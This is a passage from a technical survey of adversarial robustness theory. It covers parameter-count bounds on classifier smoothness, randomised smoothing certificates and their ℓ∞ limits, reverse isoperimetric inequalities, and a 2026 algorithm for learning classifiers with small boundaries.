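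Isoperimetry alone limits the stability of many classifiers. The signed distance from an input to the decision boundary, counted as negative on one side, has a Lipschitz constant of 1, so it stays close to its mean. If a classifier gives each label to half of a c-isoperimetric distribution, its class stability is therefore at most about 4.2·√(c/d), however many parameters it has. Since the new law requires p ≥ n, its limit is never of a smaller order than this. The law adds most for classifiers that give nearly all of a cluster the same label and memorise a few exceptions, because the isoperimetric argument does not apply to them.

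Von Berg and colleagues tested fully connected networks with four or eight hidden layers on MNIST and CIFAR-10. They varied the width from 128 to 2,048 neurons per layer and trained each network to at least 99% training accuracy. To estimate class stability, they ran several Euclidean attacks on each test image and recorded the smallest change that altered the network's classification. On CIFAR-10, stability and test accuracy both rose with width and then levelled off, though accuracy remained around 50%. Stability rose similarly in convolutional networks and in networks whose neurons output only 0 or 1.

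The results agree with the law but do not test its central claim, which is a limit on how stable a small network can be. Stability could rise with width for other reasons. For eight-layer networks on MNIST, stability initially fell as width increased. The narrowest networks needed up to seven passes through the data to reach 99% accuracy, while the widest needed two. When von Berg and colleagues gave every network seven passes, stability rose with width throughout. Training length, as well as width, therefore affected the measured stability.

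The measured distances also have errors in both directions. An attack may miss the nearest point where the label changes, which makes the estimate too high. If no attack succeeded within a distance of 2, the researchers recorded 2, which may be too low.

In another experiment, von Berg and colleagues trained networks on Gaussian inputs in 784 dimensions and increased the variance. At low variance, stability rose with width and levelled off. At high variance, it fell again for the widest networks, which they connect with weaker concentration. But multiplying all inputs by a constant changes every distance by the same factor, so concentration relative to typical distances stays the same. The difference more likely comes from training or from the cap on measured distances.

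### Log-concave data and other metric spaces

In November 2026, Peter extended the law to distributions with heavier tails. The new assumption is exponential concentration, which replaces the Gaussian tail in c-isoperimetry with

2·exp(−√d·t/(√c·L)).

The 2026 proof of the Kannan–Lovász–Simonovits conjecture implies that suitably scaled log-concave distributions satisfy this condition with a constant c that does not depend on the dimension d. Klartag's 2023 bound would have weakened the law by a factor of √(log d).

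The original rate √(nd/p) still holds, with the same constant, if Q ≤ 61n, where Q is p times a logarithmic factor plus a small term. This covers only models that are small relative to their training set. With 50,000 examples, Q can be at most about 3 million, so a model with 10 million parameters is too large. The condition also implies that √(nd/Q) is at least √(d/61), or 7.1 for d = 3,072, so it excludes the large models for which the law would allow a Lipschitz constant near 1.

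For larger models, Peter proves a weaker rate. With exponential tails, the probability that one very smooth function matches the noise falls only as exp(−n√d/L), not as exp(−nd/L²). Comparing this probability with the number of functions gives a bound of order n√d/p. Bubeck and Sellke had already mentioned such a rate for data that satisfy only a Poincaré inequality.

| Assumption about the inputs | Order of the bound on L | n = 50,000, d = 3,072, p = 10 million |
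|---|---|---|
| Isoperimetry | √(nd/p) | 3.9 |
| Exponential concentration | n√d/(n + p) | 0.28 |
| Bounded inputs | √(n/p) | 0.07 |
| Bounded inputs | n^(1/d) | 1.0 |

With exponential concentration alone, we can conclude only that a constant L requires about n√d parameters, which is 2.8 million in the example instead of 154 million. Peter shows that some distributions allow smoother fits than the original rate would permit. In this construction, the coordinates are independent with two-sided exponential distributions, and each function in a huge class depends on a different coordinate. The class is so large that one function almost certainly matches the noise well enough by chance. The construction needs Q to be more than 2²⁸ times n and a dimension exponential in Q. Peter leaves open whether anything similar can happen in moderate dimensions.

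The proofs use only distances and concentration, so they extend to any metric probability space. The Lipschitz constant is then defined using that space's distance, and an effective dimension, determined by how strongly the space concentrates, replaces d. For example, the distance between two strings of 3,072 independent symbols can be the share of positions where they differ. McDiarmid's inequality then gives an effective dimension of four times the number of positions, so √(nd/p) becomes 7.8 for the same n and p. The result for log-concave distributions doesn't transfer because it relies on Euclidean geometry.

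The law also holds for ℓ∞ distance, as Bubeck and Sellke had expected of some version of it. Because ℓ∞ distances never exceed Euclidean ones, a model's Lipschitz constant is at least as large in ℓ∞ as in Euclidean distance, so the bound of order 3.9 still applies. But two Gaussian inputs scaled to length 1 are typically only 0.094 apart in ℓ∞. Giving them opposite labels of −1 and 1 requires a Lipschitz constant of 21, so at 10 million parameters the law adds no further restriction for this distance.

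## Can the same inequalities guarantee robustness?

The limits on robustness all depend on error regions growing at some minimum rate. A robustness certificate instead needs a limit on how quickly a classifier's answers can change as we move away from an input. Many classifiers don't satisfy a useful limit of this kind, but we can turn any classifier into one that does by averaging its answers over random noise. As before, n is the dimension of the input.

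### Randomised smoothing

Take any base classifier, such as an ordinary neural network. The smoothed classifier adds independent Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ to every coordinate of an input x, and returns the label that the base classifier gives most often to the noisy copies. Let pA be the probability of that label and pB the probability of the runner-up. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, prove that no change to x of Euclidean length less than

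R = (σ/2)·(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB))

can alter the smoothed classifier's answer. For σ = 0.5, pA = 0.99 and pB = 0.01, this radius is 1.16. Earlier proofs by other researchers gave smaller radii.

We cannot compute pA exactly for a neural network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it.

1. Classify 100 noisy copies and take the most common label as a guess.
2. Classify 100,000 new copies and use the share with that label to calculate a lower confidence bound on pA.
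3. If the bound is above ½, return the label with the radius σ·Φ⁻¹(bound). Otherwise abstain.

The last step uses 1 minus the bound in place of pB. With the paper's settings, the chance of returning a radius that is too large is at most 0.1%. The number of copies also limits the radius. Even if all 100,000 get the same label, the largest radius we can certify is 3.81σ, or 1.91 for σ = 0.5.

The theorem holds for any base classifier, but the radius is useful only if that classifier handles noise well. Cohen and colleagues therefore trained theirs on noisy images.

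### Why half-spaces are the worst case

Let A be the set of points to which the base classifier gives the top label. Moving x by a vector δ moves the centre of the noise by δ, and we want to know how much probability A can lose. At a point z, the ratio of the new noise density to the old one is

exp(δ·(z − x)/σ² − |δ|²/(2σ²)),

which depends only on how far z lies in the direction of δ. A loses the most if it consists of the points where this ratio is lowest. Replacing any of them with equally probable points where the ratio is higher would raise A's probability after the move. This is the Neyman–Pearson lemma from statistical testing, and here it makes the worst A a half-space with its boundary perpendicular to δ.

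That half-space extends a distance σ·Φ⁻¹(pA) beyond x, so after the move its probability is Φ(Φ⁻¹(pA) − |δ|/σ). By the same argument, the runner-up's probability is at most Φ(Φ⁻¹(pB) + |δ|/σ). The two expressions are equal when |δ| = R.

R is the largest radius that can be guaranteed from pA and pB alone, because if the base classifier's regions were these half-spaces, some perturbation just larger than R would change the smoothed classifier's answer. With two classes and a linear base classifier, smoothing changes no labels, and R is exactly the distance to the boundary. Ford and colleagues could only use the distance to a flat boundary to predict the robustness of ordinary networks, but the smoothed classifier is guaranteed to be robust up to that distance.

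### One shift and every shift

The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality also has half-spaces as its extreme case, but it concerns a different operation. Suppose the base classifier errs on a set E that contains a share a of the noisy copies of x. An attacker who moves x by a distance b applies one shift to all the copies, because the classifier adds the noise afterwards. Expanding E by b instead allows each copy to move in its own best direction. So

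share of errors after one shift ≤ Φ(Φ⁻¹(a) + b/σ) ≤ share of copies within b of an error.

Both are equalities if E is a half-space and the shift points straight towards it, but for other sets the quantities they bound can differ greatly. In the earlier example with σ = 0.1 and 3,072 dimensions, the errors are all the points more than 5.71 from a photograph, which include 1% of its noisy copies. Moving the photograph by 0.23 raises this share only to about 1.2%, although 83% of the copies have an error within 0.23. A smoothed classifier can therefore be robust at x even when the base classifier is fragile at most of the noisy copies.

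Concentration still limits how robust a smoothed classifier can be. For example, if the classifier splits standard Gaussian inputs evenly between two labels, at least 98% of them lie within distance 2.33 of an input with the other label, so at most 2% can have a valid certified radius above 2.33.

### Certified accuracy in 2025 and 2026

Certified accuracy is the share of test images that a classifier labels correctly with at least a given certified radius. The table shows certified accuracy for ImageNet, with pixel values between 0 and 1. A change of length 1 could alter 1,000 pixel values by 8 steps each on the usual 0-to-255 scale.

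| Method | Radius 0 | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1 | Radius 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smoothing in 2019, best σ for each radius | 67% | 49% | 37% | 19% |
| Noise removal before classifying, σ = 0.5 | 74.4% | 64.4% | 52.4% | 0% |
| Noise removal before classifying, σ = 1 | 56.0% | 47.8% | 37.4% | 24.0% |
| Noise level chosen for each image | 74.0% | 60.6% | 48.0% | 17.0% |

The first row comes from Cohen and colleagues, and the others come from *Dual Randomized Smoothing* by Sun, Mao and Vechev (2025). The second and third rows use a 2023 method in which a diffusion model, a type of image generator, removes the noise before a large network classifies the image. More noise allows larger radii but destroys more of the image. The 0% entry appears because Sun and colleagues used 10,000 noisy copies, which limits the certified radius to 3.20σ, or 1.60 for σ = 0.5.

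Their own method chooses σ separately for each image. This could invalidate the certificate, since an attacker might change the choice of σ. They prove that the certificate still holds if σ is constant within the certified radius, and they ensure this by also smoothing the network that chooses σ. The final radius is the smaller of the two networks' radii. Certifying one CIFAR-10 image took 22.6 seconds on average, compared with 14.1 for ordinary smoothing. The method is a compromise across radii. On CIFAR-10 at radius 0.5, it certified 45.3% of images, while a fixed σ of 0.25 certified 57.0% there but none at radius 1.

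Simpler images allow much higher figures. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) reports 92.0% on MNIST at radius 1.25.

*Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) reports 76.1% on CIFAR-10 at an ℓ1 radius of 3, where the best earlier method in its comparison reached 29.2%. But it uses a linear approximation of the network near each input to calculate how noise affects the output, so its figures depend on how good that approximation is, whereas sampling needs no assumption about the network.

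### Certificates for the largest single change

Changing every coordinate by ε moves an input a Euclidean distance of ε√n. We can therefore turn a Euclidean certificate into an ℓ∞ one by dividing its radius by √n. For CIFAR-10, a radius of 1.16 becomes 0.021, or about 5 steps out of 255. The common ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 corresponds to a Euclidean radius of 1.74. The method of Sun and colleagues certifies only about 9% of images at that radius. The leading network on RobustBench withstands the standard attacks on 73.7% of images at the same ℓ∞ budget, though without a guarantee.

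Other noise distributions do not help much. Kumar, Levine and colleagues (2020), in *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness*, consider noise that is independent and identically distributed across coordinates, with a symmetric, continuous distribution of variance σ². If pA is at least ½, the largest ℓ∞ radius we can certify from pA and pB is at most

(σ/(2√2·√n))·(1/√(1 − pA) + 1/√pB).

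For pA = 0.99 and pB = 0.01, this is only three times the Gaussian radius. The proof uses a base classifier that depends only on the sum of the coordinates. The noise in this sum has a standard deviation of σ√n, but an attacker who changes every coordinate by ε shifts the sum by εn. Once ε is a moderate multiple of σ/√n, the shift exceeds the noise. Uniform noise is much worse, with a radius below 2√3·σ/n however confident the classifier is.

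Blum, Dick and colleagues (2020), in *Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images*, allow any noise distribution, even with dependent coordinates. Suppose we want a certificate at ℓ∞ budget b for every base classifier whose top label leads the runner-up by more than δ. Then shifting the noise by any vector within the budget may change the probability of any event by at most δ. They prove that this requires a mean squared noise per coordinate of at least

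(b²n/800)·(1 − δ)/δ²,

so the noise variance has to grow in proportion to n. The constant is loose. For a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, b = 8/255 and δ = ½, the bound gives a root-mean-square noise of at least 0.61 per pixel value, while Gaussian noise would need a standard deviation of about 18. Both are large on a scale from 0 to 1.

These theorems limit certificates that must hold for every base classifier, so a certificate that also used a particular network's structure could be larger. The decline in the certifiable ℓ∞ radius with n also assumes a fixed noise level, and Cohen and colleagues point out that larger images tolerate more noise. If each pixel becomes an m-by-m block, as with the enlarged MNIST digits, averaging each block lets a classifier withstand m times as much noise. Since √n also grows by a factor of m, the radius stays the same. Real photographs gain less, because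 noise hides their finer detail. Still, with σ = 1, the noise-removal method correctly labels 56.0% of images from ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, and only 48.0% from CIFAR-10, which has ten, although the ImageNet network is also larger.

### Reverse isoperimetric inequalities

Another way to guarantee robustness is to limit the size of the boundaries of a classifier's regions. A set of a given size can have an arbitrarily large boundary, because the boundary can wiggle without limit. *Reverse Euclidean and Gaussian isoperimetric inequalities for parallel sets with applications* (Jog, 2020) rules this out by considering only sets formed by expanding another set by some distance r. These are unions of balls of radius r, so they have no arbitrarily thin spikes or tiny islands.

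Such sets arise in robust classification. For two classes and a known budget, the optimal transport argument gives a best classifier, and one of its regions is a set expanded by the budget.

Jog proves that an r-expansion with volume V has a surface area of at most 2^(2n−1)·n·V/r. *Reverse isoperimetric inequalities for parallel sets* (2021) lowers this bound to n·V/r, which is the best possible because a ball of radius r attains it. In ten dimensions, the constant falls from about 5 million to 10. The proof scales space down by a factor of r, which turns the r-expansion of a set S into the 1-expansion of S/r. The volume of this 1-expansion cannot increase as r grows, so the volume of the original expansion grows no faster than rⁿ. Differentiating gives the bound on surface area.

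Expanding the set by a further distance b therefore multiplies its volume by at most (1 + b/r)ⁿ. A defender needs an upper limit like this, but in high dimensions it is useful only for very small b. The factor stays below 2.72 if b is at most r/n, but for b = r/100 in 3,072 dimensions it is about 2 × 10¹³.

For the Gaussian distribution, Jog bounds the surface area, measured by probability instead of volume, by a constant times the larger of 1 and 1/r, where the constant also grows exponentially with n. Jog uses this to bound the time needed to learn such sets and the number of samples needed to estimate the lowest error under attack. The learning method takes time exponential in the square of the surface area, so the bound on learning time is doubly exponential in n.

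### Learning a robust classifier

*Geometrically Constrained Learning I* (Lange, Marcussen and Vasilyan, 2026) directly assumes that the classifier's boundary is small. The prediction-change risk at distance b is the probability that a random input lies within b of an input with a different label. A classifier has boundary profile K if this risk is at most Kb for every b > 0. For standard Gaussian inputs in n dimensions, the profile is at most 1 for a half-space, of order √(log m) for an intersection of m half-spaces, and of order n^(1/4) for a convex set. Isoperimetry gives a lower bound on the risk. If a classifier gives each of two labels to half of the inputs, at least about 8% of inputs lie within 0.1 of the boundary.

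Their theorem, from November 2026, assumes standard Gaussian inputs but allows any relationship between inputs and labels. Let opt be the lowest error rate of any classifier with profile K ≥ 1. For a budget b ≤ 1/K, their algorithm finds, with high probability, a classifier with an error rate of at most opt + O(ε) and a prediction-change risk of at most O(Kb). Its running time is

n^Õ(K²/ε² + K⁴b²/ε⁴),

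where Õ hides constants and logarithmic factors. If Kb is at most of order ε, the exponent is about K²/ε². This nearly matches a known lower bound for algorithms that use the data only through statistical averages, even if they make no attempt at robustness. Choosing ε = Kb gives an adversarial risk, under the original-label definition, of at most opt + O(Kb).

Earlier algorithms could match the accuracy by fitting a polynomial to the labels and applying a threshold, but the resulting classifier could be fragile. For example, the sign of the product of 100 coordinates is a polynomial classifier, and 55% of Gaussian inputs lie within 0.01 of its boundary. Smoothing a classifier afterwards can destroy its accuracy, because noise large enough to remove small, isolated regions of fragile predictions also erases thin regions that are necessary for accuracy.

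Lange and colleagues instead build robustness into the fitting. Finding the highest and lowest values of a polynomial within distance b of an input is too hard in general, so they add one coordinate, s, and fit a polynomial Q(x, s) whose values at s = 0 predict the labels. They require Q to rise at least as fast when s increases as it can change when x moves. For every x′ within b of x, this gives

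Q(x, −b) ≤ Q(x′, 0) ≤ Q(x, b).

If the threshold for the label lies outside this range, no attack within the budget can change the label. The algorithm keeps the average width of the range below a constant times Kb, so a random threshold rarely falls inside it. The actual algorithm enforces the condition on slopes only on average, then smooths Q so that the condition nearly holds around most inputs. It also combines three thresholds in different parts of the space to keep the error close to opt.

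A suitable Q can be constructed from an accurate classifier of profile K by expanding by s the region where it outputs 1, or shrinking the region by |s| if s is negative. Because of the geometry of expansion, the function that equals 1 inside the new region and 0 outside has the required properties, except that it jumps at the boundary. Smoothing this function and keeping only its low-degree terms gives the polynomial. Lange and colleagues credit OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with proposing the extra coordinate.

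The algorithm is far from practical. With K = 1, ε = 0.1 and n = 3,072, it takes about 10³⁴⁹ steps, even ignoring the hidden factors. The extension to other strongly log-concave distributions depends on an unproved assumption about polynomial approximation. With no assumption about the inputs, learning can require exponentially many examples, because the data may consist of exponentially many well-separated points with unrelated labels.
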